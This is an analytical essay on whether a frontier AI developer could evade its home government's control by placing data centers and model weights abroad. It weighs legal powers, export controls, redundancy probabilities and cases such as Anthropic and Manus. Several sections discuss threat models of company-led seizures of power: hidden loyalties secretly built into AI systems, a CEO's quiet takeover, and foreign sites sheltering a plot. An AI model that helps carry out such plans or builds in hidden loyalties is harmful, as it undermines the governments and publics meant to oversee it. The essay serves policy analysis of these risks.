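# Could an AI developer escape its home government by moving data centers and model weights abroad?

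## Why it matters where data centers and model weights are

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Its home state is the country where it is incorporated and headquartered, which for all three is the United States. The home state can tax the company, regulate it, take it to court and, as a last resort, send officers to its premises. But much of a frontier developer's equipment can be located anywhere with enough electricity, and American companies are now building very large data centers in the Gulf, especially in the United Arab Emirates. A foreign country that has such data centers, or copies of a company's models, on its territory is a host state. The question is whether a frontier developer could place so much of its operations in a host state that orders from its home state would no longer have any effect.

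### What a company would have to move

Today's AI models are files of numbers called weights. During training, a program runs huge amounts of text and other data through the model and adjusts the weights slightly after each batch to improve the model's predictions. Running the finished model, for instance to answer a customer's question, is called inference. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough chips can do inference, with or without the developer's permission.

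Model weights are easy to carry. Developers seldom publish the size of their models, but a model with a trillion weights, at one or two bytes each, would take up one or two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. A company that copies its weights abroad then has them in two countries.

Compute, the computing power that AI needs, is much harder to move. It consists of hundreds of thousands of chips in buildings that draw as much power as a city. In early 2026, Anthropic had about a million of Amazon's Trainium2 chips on the way through a single project, a 2.2-gigawatt campus, according to *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, an essay by the AI policy writer Anton Leicht on whether American allies could lure a developer away. Leicht describes frontier developers as "fairly thin wrappers around available compute". That probably understates what their researchers contribute, but these companies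 do need more than their staff and laptops to move abroad.

Few engineering constraints tie the chips to the home state. Training requires constant traffic among the chips, which favors putting them in one place. That place can be far from customers because training, unlike much inference, does not require constant traffic with users. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* (2023), a paper on the role of poorer countries in AI governance, makes the same point about data centers in the global south.

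Whoever controls a foreign data center with a copy of the weights can run today's model but can't necessarily develop the next one. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, writes that a government that seized data centers on its own soil could run frontier AI at large scale but could not advance the frontier. A developer with its researchers on site would be in a better position than such a government, but it would still need money to pay them and a supply of new chips. *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, an essay from the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, lists four things a company would have to move to become fully independent: chips, employees, money and intellectual property, which includes the weights.

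### The skeptical argument about a company that seizes power

The question matters because a company might use its models to take power for itself. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of Forethought, a research organization, describe how a small group, or even one person, could do this. Earlier coup leaders needed soldiers and officials, who could refuse. AI systems that do the same work would remove that check. The paper focuses on three dangers: a leader could make AI systems loyal to himself instead of to his office or the law, someone could secretly build such a loyalty into systems that others then trust, and a few people could keep the most dangerous capabilities for themselves. Heads of AI companies are among the possible plotters, along with heads of state and military officers.

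Amodei puts AI companies on his own list of those who might misuse AI for power, below China's Communist Party, democracies with strong AI industries, and undemocratic countries with large data centers. What companies mainly lack, he writes, is "the legitimacy and infrastructure of a state". The skeptical argument starts from that lack:

1. To seize power, or to hold out against its government, a company needs buildings, electricity, staff and bank accounts.
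2. These lie in a territory, and the government that the company defies controls that territory.
3. That government commands police and an army, and the company has neither.
4. So the government can stop the company, however capable the company's models are.

Two well-known versions of the argument came out of a dispute in early 2026. Anthropic would not let the US Department of War, formerly the Department of Defense, use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The department moved to label the company a "supply chain risk", which threatened its business with every military contractor. In *Anthropic and Alignment*, published in his technology newsletter Stratechery, Ben Thompson argued that if AI comes to matter as much as nuclear weapons, the United States will not tolerate "an independent power structure" outside its control. He thinks the company must accept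 a subordinate place, or the government will destroy it or remove its chief executive. The economics writer Noah Smith built on this argument in *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*, published in his newsletter Noahpinion. He argued that a state must keep its monopoly on force, because a state that a private militia can defeat can no longer make laws or keep the public safe. American law lets a citizen own a gun but not a tank with a working main gun or a nuclear bomb. Smith reasons that if frontier AI becomes that powerful a weapon, no state will leave it in private hands. A commenter on Noahpinion wrote that if Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, tried to become a dictator, the military could just cut the power lines to his data centers.

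Thompson and Smith mostly argue about what a government would want to do, and more or less take for granted that, for now, it could do it. Smith does not think governments will always have this advantage over companies. He imagines a company that wins the race to superintelligence and leaves the US government as one more "legacy organization". He concludes that states will try to take control of frontier AI early, which makes sense only if waiting is dangerous, so the skeptical argument holds only for a limited time.

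Its third step is open to attack without any move abroad. *Could a company overpower nations*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a future in which the police and the military depend entirely on one company's AI, so the government's commands would pass through systems the company controls. The AI Futures Project, a group that writes forecasts and scenarios about advanced AI, tells a similar story in *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, where the CEO doesn't need to move abroad to take power.

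Moving data centers and model weights abroad undermines the second step, the premise that the company's assets are within the government's reach. The company still needs its data centers and the home state still has its army, but the data centers are now in another government's territory, where that government's police can cut their power just as easily. The premise usually fails only in part, because a company has many kinds of assets and some will nearly always stay behind. The outcome depends on whether the home state can use the assets it can still reach to stop the company from using the rest.

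### Making rules, judging and enforcing

A state's laws apply to its companies abroad, but its police cannot enforce them there. International lawyers therefore distinguish three kinds of jurisdiction. Jurisdiction to prescribe is the authority to make rules, jurisdiction to adjudicate is the authority of courts to hear a case, and jurisdiction to enforce, or enforcement jurisdiction, is the authority to carry out a rule or judgment by compulsion. Ryngaert, a professor of international law at Utrecht, sets out these distinctions in a review of the American Law Institute's Restatement (Fourth), a standard summary of US foreign relations law.

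Under the older *Restatement (Third) of Foreign Relations Law of the United States*, a state may, within limits, make law for the activities of its nationals "outside as well as within its territory", and for conduct abroad that has substantial effects at home. Under a section of the Restatement (Fourth) reproduced on the open casebook site H2O, international law also recognizes a state's authority to make law for persons, property and conduct inside its borders. An American company's data center in the Emirates is therefore legitimately subject to both American and Emirati law.

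Suppose the US government orders an American developer to shut down a model running in Abu Dhabi. The order binds the company wherever its machines are. If the company refuses, a US court can fine it, and if it doesn't pay, US marshals, armed if necessary, can seize its property in California, according to *International Law*, a chapter in a business-law textbook. But the marshals would need the Emirati government's consent to enter the data center in Abu Dhabi. That government could send in its own police, and it could also order the company to keep the model running. The company would then have to break one country's law, and it would presumably obey the government that could hurt it more.

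The home state mostly governs machines abroad indirectly, by putting pressure on people and property at home. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, which it could do without sending officials anywhere. According to *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), lawyers saw the order as the first use of export controls against access to a running model. The home state can put the same kind of pressure on a firm that operates a data center abroad. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Yi, Nie and colleagues, 2025) examined 775 data center projects outside the United States to estimate how often the operator's nationality could bring a site under foreign legal authority. It concluded that operators give the US government leverage over chips that have already left the country, and that building data centers does not secure a country's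 digital sovereignty if foreigners run them.

The US government therefore still has most of the control that matters over a data center in Abu Dhabi if its operator, passwords, engineers and bank accounts are all American, even though US marshals cannot enter it. To escape that control, the company would have to move much more than the chips.

### Sudden flight, gradual build-up and a lasting split

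In a sudden flight, a company tries to take everything at once or abandons whatever it cannot take, a strategy that Redwood Research calls "cut losses and escape". Its essay compares this to Lockheed Martin, the arms maker, suddenly announcing a move to Canada. Nearly all the company's assets would still be at home when the government learned of the plan, so the skeptical argument would fully apply. Leicht, who would like to see more of the American AI industry in allied countries, is no more hopeful about a quick move. He tells Europeans who hoped to lure Anthropic abroad after its dispute with the Pentagon that they could not match its compute or its access to investors.

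In a gradual build-up, which takes years, a company puts some of its new data centers abroad, then some of its staff and business, each time for a commercial reason and with the home state's knowledge. Leicht recommends something close to this to US allies. He hopes that a "sizeable minority" of American developers' compute, business activity and government cooperation will end up in other democracies, in close communication with Washington, which would keep the right to set some red lines. Redwood Research expects that even gradual moves would provoke a substantial backlash. In the LessWrong comments on *Frontier AI companies probably can't leave the US*, a reader objected that data centers were already being built in the Middle East and that the president was going out of his way to allow chip sales to China. The author agreed that this was weak evidence of a more permissive administration,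 but thought the leniency would not extend to a frontier company that wanted to leave. Both may be right, because a government can welcome each new data center abroad and still forbid the company to leave, provided it notices in time which step would make leaving possible.

In a lasting split, a company keeps its headquarters and most of its researchers in its home state, while data centers and copies of its model weights stay permanently in one or more host states. This arrangement is called divided sovereignty because the company's people, money, data centers and weights are under different governments. Each government can shut down the part of the company in its own territory, but perhaps none can shut down all of it. Weights can exist in several places at once, so a raid on the headquarters would not remove the copy abroad, and a host state that switched off its data center would not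 affect the copy at home.

A host state may gain more from having part of a developer on its territory than from a complete move, which would invite a fight with Washington. Leicht notes that the host can enforce a contract for access to the company's models by threatening to shut its local data center. Countries that together could shut down a tenth of the world's inference compute could raise prices everywhere. He compares them to members of the oil cartel OPEC, whose single-digit shares of world supply have often shielded them from pressure by larger powers. But the host government would hold this leverage, and could use it against the company as well as others.

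### Avoiding regulation and sheltering a seizure of power

Most of the reasons people give for moving AI companies abroad are unrelated to coups. Redwood Research mentions democratic backsliding, the use of government power against disfavored firms, and restrictive federal regulation, and adds that companies have already threatened to relocate to try to prevent regulation. The campaign group ControlAI, which wants a ban on superintelligence, warns in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?* that American companies could respond to a ban on new data centers by building them in countries such as the UAE or China. After the order of June 2026, The Garrison Center's opinion piece *If the US Government Won't Respect Freedom of Speech* urged AI firms to move. Governments can also cause such moves unintentionally. *Can apparent bystanders distinctively shape an outcome?* raises the possibility that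 data protection laws will force developers to do some training outside their home countries.

Moving data centers or model weights abroad for lower taxes, cheaper power or lighter rules is ordinary business conduct. Firms have long chosen locations for these reasons. A company that does so accepts that some government will rule it and is not trying to replace one. The move can still have serious consequences, for instance if a developer escapes a safety rule that its home state had good reason to impose.

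A company, or a faction within it, could also use sites abroad to shelter a seizure of power, keeping its models running while the home state tried to stop it. This is hypothetical, with no known attempts. It also doesn't fit well with the ways of taking power that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe. Hidden loyalties in AI systems help a plotter only if the government keeps using those systems, and a company that left would lose its government customers and alarm everyone else. A plotter would do better to stay at home and keep quiet, like the chief executive in the scenario from the AI Futures Project.

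Foreign data centers seem more plausible as a backup for such a plot than as its first step. A company could build them for commercial reasons, keep a copy of its weights there, and still be able to run its models if its government closed the American sites. An honest expansion would use the same buildings, so the home government could not distinguish it from a plot by inspecting them. It would have to check who holds the passwords, where the weights are, and whether the people in charge still obey its orders.

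## The case that assets abroad would weaken the home government

A company with assets abroad doesn't need to win a fight with its home government in order to weaken it. It only needs to make the fight slower and more expensive. The strongest version of the argument has four steps:

1. The home government's police can seize model weights at home, but they cannot seize a copy that the company keeps in another country.
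2. A friendly state with large data centers offers somewhere to run that copy.
3. That state has reasons to refuse to hand over the copy or switch off the machines. It may earn money from the company, rely on its models, or want influence over AI.
4. The home government therefore has to persuade, pay or coerce another government. That takes time, and the model keeps running in the meantime.

A government can cut off the electricity to a data center at home the same day it decides to act. If the data center is abroad, the government has to send diplomats, offer something or threaten sanctions, and the host can drag out the talks. A three-month delay would only postpone a safety rule by three months, but it might give a company that is seizing power enough time to succeed. The argument therefore matters most for a seizure of power, which is a much less likely use of a foreign site than avoiding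 a safety rule.

Places abroad to run a copy of a model may well exist soon. The National's *Trump's threat on AI data centres could be an opportunity* (2026) describes a planned five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi that will include Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster involving OpenAI, several other American companies and G42, the Emirates' state-backed AI company. In Saudi Arabia, the state-owned company Humain aims for more than six gigawatts by 2034. Some hosts have also invested in the developers. MGX, Abu Dhabi's AI investment fund, has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war* (2026), and would presumably lose money if an American order ruined one of them.

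The argument also assumes that a company's leaders would defy an order from the home government, and that engineers on site with the right passwords would go along with them. According to The Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026), Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality when the order of June 2026 arrived, so it switched the two models off for everyone outside the United States. A copy of the weights in Abu Dhabi would have made no difference, because Anthropic complied.

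A reader who commented on Redwood Research's essay objected that the timing doesn't work. If a company already has a model that could change the balance of power between states, its home country has that model too, because it can send marines to seize the servers. If the company doesn't have such a model yet, it has no special leverage over anyone. This is a good objection to a sudden move abroad but a weaker one to a gradual build-up there, since the company could send a copy of its new model to its foreign sites on the day training ends, unless the home state controls when weights may leave.

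### When division protects a company

A company spread over three countries may be safer because three governments are harder to sway than one, but this depends on how its sites work together.

Suppose a company has sites in the United States, the Emirates and a third country, and each government independently acts against the site on its own territory with an invented probability of 0.7. If each site can run the model alone, the model is stopped only if all three governments act, which has a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or 0.34. If the sites depend on each other, for instance because the weights are in one country, the passwords in another and the chips in the third, any one government can stop the model. The probability that at least one acts is 1 − (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3), or 0.97.

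A company with everything in one country would have a 0.7 probability of being stopped. Splitting its sites among three countries roughly halves that risk if any one site can keep the model running, but makes it much higher if all three are required. If any two of the three are enough, the probability is 0.78, slightly worse than staying in one country.

The same company may be able to run its current model from any of the three countries. But the US government alone could stop it from developing the next one, because nearly all its researchers are in California.

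Companies have ordinary reasons to want redundancy. In March 2026, strikes during the war with Iran hit two of Amazon's cloud facilities in the Emirates. In September, according to EnterpriseAM, Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept only in one of its Emirati zones. A developer that keeps full copies in several countries in case of war or power failure also gets some protection from governments, even if that was not its aim.

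Redundancy has a drawback in this example too. A government can take a site's weights instead of switching off its machines. If each of the three governments independently did that with probability 0.7, there would be a 0.97 probability that at least one of them ended up with a copy. The company would probably still be running its model somewhere, but it would no longer be the only one able to run it.

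### Governments influence one another

The 0.34 figure assumes that each government decides independently of the others, which is doubtful when one of them is the United States. Under a US rule of July 2026, G42 and its cloud division Core42 can buy advanced American chips without an export license until April 2027. After that, according to EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026), they must have become American companies or get renewed approval from the Commerce Department. Export control experts say they have never seen such a condition and don't know how G42 could meet it. The Emirates also host US military bases and rely on American security commitments. The National reports that in November 2026 the country was among nine US partners that pledged to safeguard sensitive AI technology. An Emirati government that wants chips next year has a strong reason to listen if Washington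 asks it to close a site.

Suppose the two host governments usually follow Washington. Each acts with probability 0.9 if Washington acts and 0.23 if it doesn't. Each host still acts with probability 0.7 overall, but the probability that all three governments act is now 0.7 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 0.57. The company with redundant sites therefore loses nearly two thirds of the protection it gained by dividing its operations among the three countries. The company with dependent sites is somewhat better off than before, because all three governments are now more likely to hold back at the same time.

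| How the company's sites work | Who must act to stop the model | Probability if governments act independently | Probability if hosts usually follow Washington |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything is in one country | That country's government | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Any one of three sites is enough | All three governments | 0.34 | 0.57 |
| Any two of three sites are enough | Two of the three governments | 0.78 | 0.71 |
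| All three sites are necessary | Any one government | 0.97 | 0.82 |

A host that resents American pressure, or is backed by a rival power, might be less likely to act when Washington asks, so a company with duplicate assets there would be safer than it would be among indifferent governments. However, the hosts with the most American chips tend to have the closest ties to the United States.

Sites under separate governments can also share a supplier. According to EnterpriseAM, nearly all the Gulf's advanced chips come from Nvidia, an American company, and the alternatives from AMD and Qualcomm need the same US approvals. So even if three sites can each run today's model, all of them may need US permission to replace their chips.

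### People who want the companies to leave

In The Garrison Center's appeal to AI firms to move, which also appeared in CounterPunch, Thomas Knapp argues that the government has no right to control AI models because they are code, and courts have treated code as speech. He doesn't expect Washington to respect this, so he advises the companies to move their legal home and operations to the territory of a government that will promise not to interfere in return for investment in infrastructure and "a reasonable tax rate". He doesn't name one. In the long run he would like to see AI infrastructure in space, although he thinks that may be decades away.

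The promise seems to be the weak point of this plan. A company can bargain hard before it builds its data centers, but it can't move them afterward, and the government that made the promise also controls the courts and the police. Knapp also doesn't explain how the companies would get their chips out of the United States or buy new ones.

Several European politicians have invited Anthropic to Europe. In March 2026, after the company's dispute with the Pentagon, Matthias Mieves, digital policy spokesperson of Germany's Social Democrats, proposed offering it a base in a city such as Berlin, Paris or Munich, along with European investors and a guaranteed partnership with European governments. He told DW's *AI* (2026) that the plan probably wouldn't work but that he wanted Europe to think bigger. Daniel Abbou, who heads a German AI industry association, replied that Anthropic depends on American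 investors, cloud providers and capital markets and can't just "pack their cases and jump on a plane". London's mayor, Sadiq Khan, wrote to Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, according to City AM's *Sadiq Khan invites Anthropic to move to London*. The British government's proposals ranged from a bigger London office to a second stock listing, according to Reuters' *Britain woos Anthropic expansion after US defence clash, FT says* (2026).

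The June 2026 order gave Europeans another reason, because they lost access to models they wanted to use. Alexander Pröll, Austria's state secretary for digitalization, asked the European Commission to explore Anthropic's "strategic establishment and participation" in the European Union. As The Next Web points out, he didn't specify whether he meant a subsidiary, a shareholding or something looser.

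None of these proposals, as the press described them, includes a promise to resist an American order. The Europeans want investment and reliable access to the models, and an office in London or a subsidiary in Vienna would leave most of Anthropic's compute where it is. These offers therefore give little support to the third step of the argument, that the host would refuse to hand over a copy or switch it off.

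### People who fear that the companies will leave

Connor Leahy and Gabriel Alfour of ControlAI see the same possibility as a danger. They want the ban on superintelligence to be worldwide, with governments checking each other's compliance, so that a company would have nowhere to go. They fear such a move because they think private companies don't put American national security first. Their main evidence is a story in The New Yorker about Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. They write that Brockman "floated" moving development abroad by auctioning the company to Russia and China.

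The New Yorker's story was about a plan to get money from governments. PC Gamer's *OpenAI reportedly kicked around an 'insane' plan* quotes the key sentence, in which Brockman suggested that OpenAI could enrich itself by playing world powers against each other, "perhaps by starting a bidding war among them". Futurism's *Mutual AI Destruction* dates the idea, which insiders called the "countries plan", to 2017. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later at Anthropic, described it as a prisoner's dilemma in which every nation would feel that it had to fund the company. These accounts do not mention Brockman proposing to move staff or computers out of the United States. OpenAI calls the characterization "ridiculous" and denies that anyone took such a plan seriously. The New Yorker, which says it reviewed documents from the time, reported that executives liked the plan and dropped it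 only after employees discussed quitting.

The episode shows that a leading developer's executives may have considered using one government against another, though it is poor evidence that AI companies want to leave. It also suggests that the risk of losing researchers could discourage a move, since they are much of what the developer would be trying to protect.

Other researchers worry mainly about theft. In Transformer's *Why AI companies are eyeing the Middle East*, from late 2024, Yusuf Mahmood of the think tank RAND expected companies to find it "significantly harder" to secure weights abroad. Another researcher, Konstantin Pilz, noted that American intelligence agencies are less able to investigate and prevent theft there. This also supports the first step of the shelter argument, because a government that can't easily detect thieves at a foreign site will also find it harder to see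 what the company is doing there.

*Trump threatens massive tax on US companies building data centers overseas* (Mollman, 2026), in Newsweek, reports that on November 20, 2026, President Trump threatened "a tremendous tax" on American companies that build data centers in other countries, because otherwise "China will take all of them". He gave no details and said that he hadn't yet told his own officials. Though his concern is China, the tax might also hold back the kind of gradual build-up abroad that could one day shelter a company from its home government.

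### Leaving with the headquarters or with the next data center

Redwood Research's essay is about a company that moves everything it needs for independence, and some readers thought this set the bar too high. One pointed out that frontier developers don't necessarily run their own data centers, so a company could move to Europe and keep renting American ones. That is true, and the move might protect executives from personal pressure or put the company under friendlier corporate law. But it would do little against a determined US government, which could order the American cloud provider to cut the company off, and it would make the company dependent on a European government as well.

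Another reader argued that over two years or more, the location of today's hardware hardly matters compared with where companies make and install new hardware. This seems the better objection, since a fast-growing developer's current chips will soon be a small part of its total. Where the new ones go depends on politics, and American politics is currently pushing companies both to build at home and to go abroad. *Data center diaspora*, Sunnucks's report on the November 2026 midterm elections, cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that moratoriums could delay as many as 45% of planned US data centers. Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it was looking at sites around the world to "reduce concentration risks". Stanislav Kazanov, of the software firm Innowise, expects data centers for training to be the most likely to go abroad, since those that answer American users have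 to stay near them. Arnold Platz, who runs a Hungarian technology recycling firm, calls the shift "diversification, not an exodus", because the capital, chips and customers are still in the United States. Neither works for a frontier developer, so these are outsiders' guesses.

If Kazanov is right, the home government would lose some control over developing new models as well as running old ones. That would be a bigger change than having a few copies of finished weights abroad. It would still take years, and Washington could see the construction from the start.

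### Threatening to leave

A company might get much of what it wants from a foreign site without using it, if the home government becomes more accommodating for fear that the company will leave. The threat works only if the government believes it. Redwood Research concludes that American AI companies won't be able to gain leverage by threatening to relocate, because the government could so easily block them from leaving.

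A threat to build the next data center elsewhere is more believable than a threat to leave altogether, because a company can carry it out while keeping its staff, investors and other sites. But it is also a smaller threat, because a developer that sells to Americans must follow American rules on those sales wherever its machines are. To escape those rules, it would have to give up its American customers as well. Even so, the home government would lose construction jobs and some tax revenue, which may be enough to make it delay or soften a rule.

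The best documented case concerns a US state. In September 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California as a "last ditch" measure if regulators blocked the company's conversion from a nonprofit-controlled structure. OpenAI replied that it had "no plans to leave", according to Hoodline's *OpenAI Denies WSJ Claim Executives Weighed California Exit Amid Regulatory Heat* (2025). It is unclear whether the discussions took place or how serious they were, and OpenAI never publicly threatened to leave.

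The Decoder's *OpenAI leaders have discussed leaving California according to the Wall Street Journal* reports that about $19 billion of investment depended on OpenAI's new structure, and that the attorneys general of both California and Delaware could sue or set conditions. Moving out of California would not have ended Delaware's review, so OpenAI, like the company with dependent sites, faced two governments that could each hold up the whole deal.

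OpenAI stayed and negotiated. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), dated October 27, records the two sides' agreement on the restructuring, under which the nonprofit was to keep control of the new for-profit company. The reported talk of leaving may have softened the conditions or had no effect. OpenAI could have left the state without an export license, since its chips, bank accounts and employees would all have remained in the United States.

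## The case that the home government could stop a company from leaving

A company that leaves the United States to escape its government must either take its assets along or give them up. In a 2026 essay for Redwood Research, Anders Woodruff argues that the president could stop a company from moving its assets without asking Congress, and that a company that gave them up would lose its place among the leading developers. He concludes that frontier developers will stay in the United States for the foreseeable future, even if they badly want to leave.

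### Powers the president already has

Woodruff asks whether a company could move the four things it would need for full independence: chips, employees, money and intellectual property.

Two existing US laws cover most of what a company would need to move abroad. The Export Administration Regulations (EAR), the rules on exporting sensitive goods, software and technology, already apply to AI chips, and the president can change what they restrict. The US government has used them to keep American products from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. Shipping a chip out of the country counts as an export even if no one buys it. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president freeze assets and block transactions with a foreign connection in response to an "unusual and extraordinary threat" from abroad. Almost any move would involve deals with foreigners, such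 as a landlord or a bank, so Woodruff thinks the act could stop transfers of money, equipment and model weights even if the company left its chips behind. People who break either law can go to prison.

Woodruff grants that these measures probably wouldn't keep individual employees from leaving with their private money. The president's powers therefore cover three of the four assets, and Woodruff needs a separate argument that a company couldn't escape with its people alone.

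The courts might also object. In early 2026 the Supreme Court struck down the core of President Trump's emergency tariffs. Rozenshtein (2026), in *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic*, explains the doctrine behind the ruling, under which judges are skeptical when the executive claims vast authority from ambiguous text. Woodruff thinks the ruling has little bearing on an exit, because tariffs are taxes and he is writing about outright prohibitions. That seems right, since the emergency powers act plainly allows the president to block transactions, but a company could still sue and gain some time.

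### Leaving in secret or leaving the assets behind

A company might try to leave before the president acted. Woodruff considers this nearly impossible, because hundreds or thousands of employees would have to coordinate the move and large sums would have to change hands. Smugglers move AI chips past export controls, but often in batches of a few thousand, and a frontier developer would need to move millions. At 3,000 chips a batch, one million chips would take more than 330 shipments. If customs had only an independent 1% chance of catching each shipment, the chance of them all getting through would be under 4%, and a single seizure could reveal the plan.

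The chips are also in a few large buildings, many of them owned by cloud providers that have large American businesses to lose. A cloud provider may itself alert the government. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* cites public reports that Amazon's cloud division told US officials about a possible way around the safeguards of an Anthropic model, shortly before the June 2026 order.

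Model weights are easier to move than data centers. A ten-gigabit connection can send a two-terabyte file in under half an hour, and a few employees could arrange it. Woodruff replies that a highly capable model would look suspicious if it appeared abroad without long training runs. That would be a problem for a company pretending to have built a new model, but not for one openly running its old model abroad or keeping a copy there in reserve.

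If the company abandoned its American assets, it would need new chips. Woodruff expects the government to block the supply by threatening chip manufacturers with the loss of American equipment and software. The company would also lose its American investors and bank accounts. Nearly every major international bank wants to do business in the United States, so it would refuse the company as a customer. Even paying salaries would be difficult.

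Leicht reaches much the same conclusion from the commercial side. In early 2026, Europe's public supercomputers had roughly 57,000 AI chips, while Anthropic was expecting about a million from one project. Moving would also have forced Anthropic to restart its stock market listing on an exchange with less capital. Leicht adds that Anthropic believes the decisive period for AI is now, so it won't accept a long interruption.

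One reader of Woodruff's essay thought the argument about investors alone would have been enough to make his case, citing Crunchbase figures for 2025 of $340 billion in venture capital investment in the United States and $58 billion in Europe. Gulf state funds could be a substitute, but a company that depended on them for both money and data centers would have little independence from its new host.

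### Whether Washington would want to stop it

The president's powers would stop a company only if the president used them, and Woodruff expects officials, Congress and most of the public to support blocking an exit. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called AI dominance a "national security imperative", and the government has bought a 10% share in the chipmaker Intel. Woodruff also thinks a departure would dominate the news for weeks and make the government fear that other companies would follow.

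He expects Washington to block moves to allied countries as well. It could limit the diplomatic damage by prosecuting only the company's leaders and denying it certain American services. The United States has put this kind of pressure on allies before. It threatened some of them to make them enforce chip controls against China, and used sanctions to make European companies comply with its Iran policy.

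Events since he wrote mostly support him. Anthropic's statement on the June order, quoted by The Garrison Center, said the order covered foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including the company's own employees. A government that will lock a company's engineers out of their own models over a security weakness would probably do at least as much to keep the company from leaving. Anthropic seems to expect further government action against it. *Anthropic Warns Staff Visas Could Be 'Targeted' Under Trump* (Rahman, 2026) reports that the company's filing for a stock market listing warned investors of selective investigations, licensing restrictions and visa actions against its staff. But visa actions would be a poor way to prevent an exit, because an engineer who loses an American visa has to leave the country.

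The government's resolve has also wavered. By July 1, Washington was already opening up to Anthropic again, according to Knudsen (2026), *USA åpner opp for Anthropic igjen*, a report on the Norwegian site Digi.no. In the Pentagon dispute, the administration threatened to invoke the Defense Production Act, then apparently dropped the threat and labeled the company a supply chain risk. According to an analysis in Lawfare, this label went beyond what the statute authorizes. Weak legal grounds may not matter much in the short run. Rozenshtein notes that the Pentagon didn't need to win in court if its threat was credible enough to change Anthropic's behavior, and a threat to freeze assets would scare off a departing company's banks well before a judge ruled.

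Woodruff assumes the government is willing to act, which is likely in his scenario because the company leaves after falling out with Washington. The assumption is much weaker for a company on good terms with the president. These powers are fast because the president can use them alone, but the president can also choose not to use them. If a chief executive and a president were plotting together, the company would face no export ban, and Congress would have to pass a law over the president's objections to stop the move.

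### China's order against Manus

China has already blocked the sale of an AI company to a foreign buyer. Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out tasks on a computer without step-by-step instructions. In July 2025, the Beijing startup announced that it had moved to Singapore. That December, Meta announced that it would buy Manus, reportedly for about $2 billion, and that Manus would close its Chinese operations (Gordon 2026, *China's decision to block the $2 billion Meta-Manus deal*).

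In March 2026, China's economic planning agency summoned two of Manus's founders, who lived in Singapore, to a meeting in Beijing. Officials questioned them about foreign investment rules and told them they couldn't leave the country, although no one had charged them (The Straits Times, *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China*, citing the Financial Times). In April the agency ordered the parties to undo Manus's sale to Meta. By then, Manus employees had joined Meta and the investors had received their money. Meta didn't contest the order, and in August Manus told its users it would soon be independent again (Stanciuc, 2026, *'Independent company': Manus leaves Meta after China block*).

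Moving its headquarters gave Manus very little protection. Its founders still went to Beijing when officials summoned them, and some affiliates were still registered in China. The case supports Woodruff's view that a home state can act against a company after it has moved, as long as enough people and legal entities remain within reach. But an American president could not easily hold founders in the country without charges. Beijing also acted only against the sale to Meta, nine months after it had let the headquarters move. Gordon thinks Chinese founders may now set up abroad from the beginning, which would give Beijing less leverage over them.

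### Chip sales, weights, staff and headquarters

Woodruff gives his critics three reasons why Washington would not tolerate a company leaving, even though it tolerates chip sales and Gulf data centers. Unlike a departure, chip sales keep profits, jobs and tax revenue in the United States, and they can make other countries rely on American companies. The government can also stop the sales later, but it would struggle to bring a company back.

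The reasons Washington would resist a departure also explain why it might approve an American developer's data center in Abu Dhabi. The profits go to an American company, the Emirates come to rely on American technology, and officials can tell themselves that they could stop the next shipment. So Washington could approve a gradual build-up.

Woodruff also wrote that moving intellectual property abroad would be illegal, but a reader doubted that any export restriction covered model weights at the time. Woodruff's claim holds if the president has already issued an order, but a company that copied its weights to a foreign site beforehand might have broken no law. The June order shows that the government can restrict access to a model on short notice, but it came after the models were already in use, and such an order can't by itself delete a file in another country.

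Engineers can take jobs elsewhere. A reader gave the example of Mistral, a French developer. Its founders and many of its staff came from Meta and Google DeepMind, and it hires from American labs and buys American chips without objection from the US government. Woodruff agreed that staff could probably move, but not with the intellectual property, the money or enough chips. He added that officials would find it easier to act if many people left at once than if they left a few at a time.

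The blogger jhallard, who worked on the technical side of a frontier lab, puts more weight on staff in *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?* He thinks the knowledge of a handful of researchers can decide whether a lab is at the frontier or in the middle of the pack. But he also notes that Meta hired top researchers from its rivals, with pay packages in the tens of millions of dollars, and still had not caught up in early 2026. Meta also had plenty of money and compute, so Woodruff seems right that a departing team with neither would struggle.

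A company that moved only its headquarters and kept renting American data centers would still depend on the U.S. government. Leicht thinks the government could restrict chip exports and a foreign company's remote access to chips in the United States, even if the company rented them through an American subsidiary. He sees some irony in this because Anthropic has campaigned for strict export controls, and Chinese companies could still rent American chips remotely when he wrote.

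A different reader doubted that a company would have anywhere to go, because only the United States, China and the European Union seemed rich and independent enough, and any smaller country was in the sphere of one of them. When someone proposed Canada, the reader answered that American trade pressure gives Washington nearly absolute power over it. Another commenter thought that a company with a near-human AI system might change the balance between Canada and the United States, and suggested Saudi Arabia as a host. The host would have to withstand American pressure until the company had built that system, the period when the company would most need American chips.

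### A sudden exit and an approved expansion

Woodruff makes a strong case that the government could stop a sudden exit, mainly because of chips and banks. The company couldn't move enough chips abroad, couldn't easily buy new ones and would have trouble paying its staff. Even if the government were slow or lost its first court case, most of the company's compute would still be in American buildings. Woodruff's claim that weights can't leave is doubtful, but his conclusion doesn't depend on it, because weights are of little use without chips.

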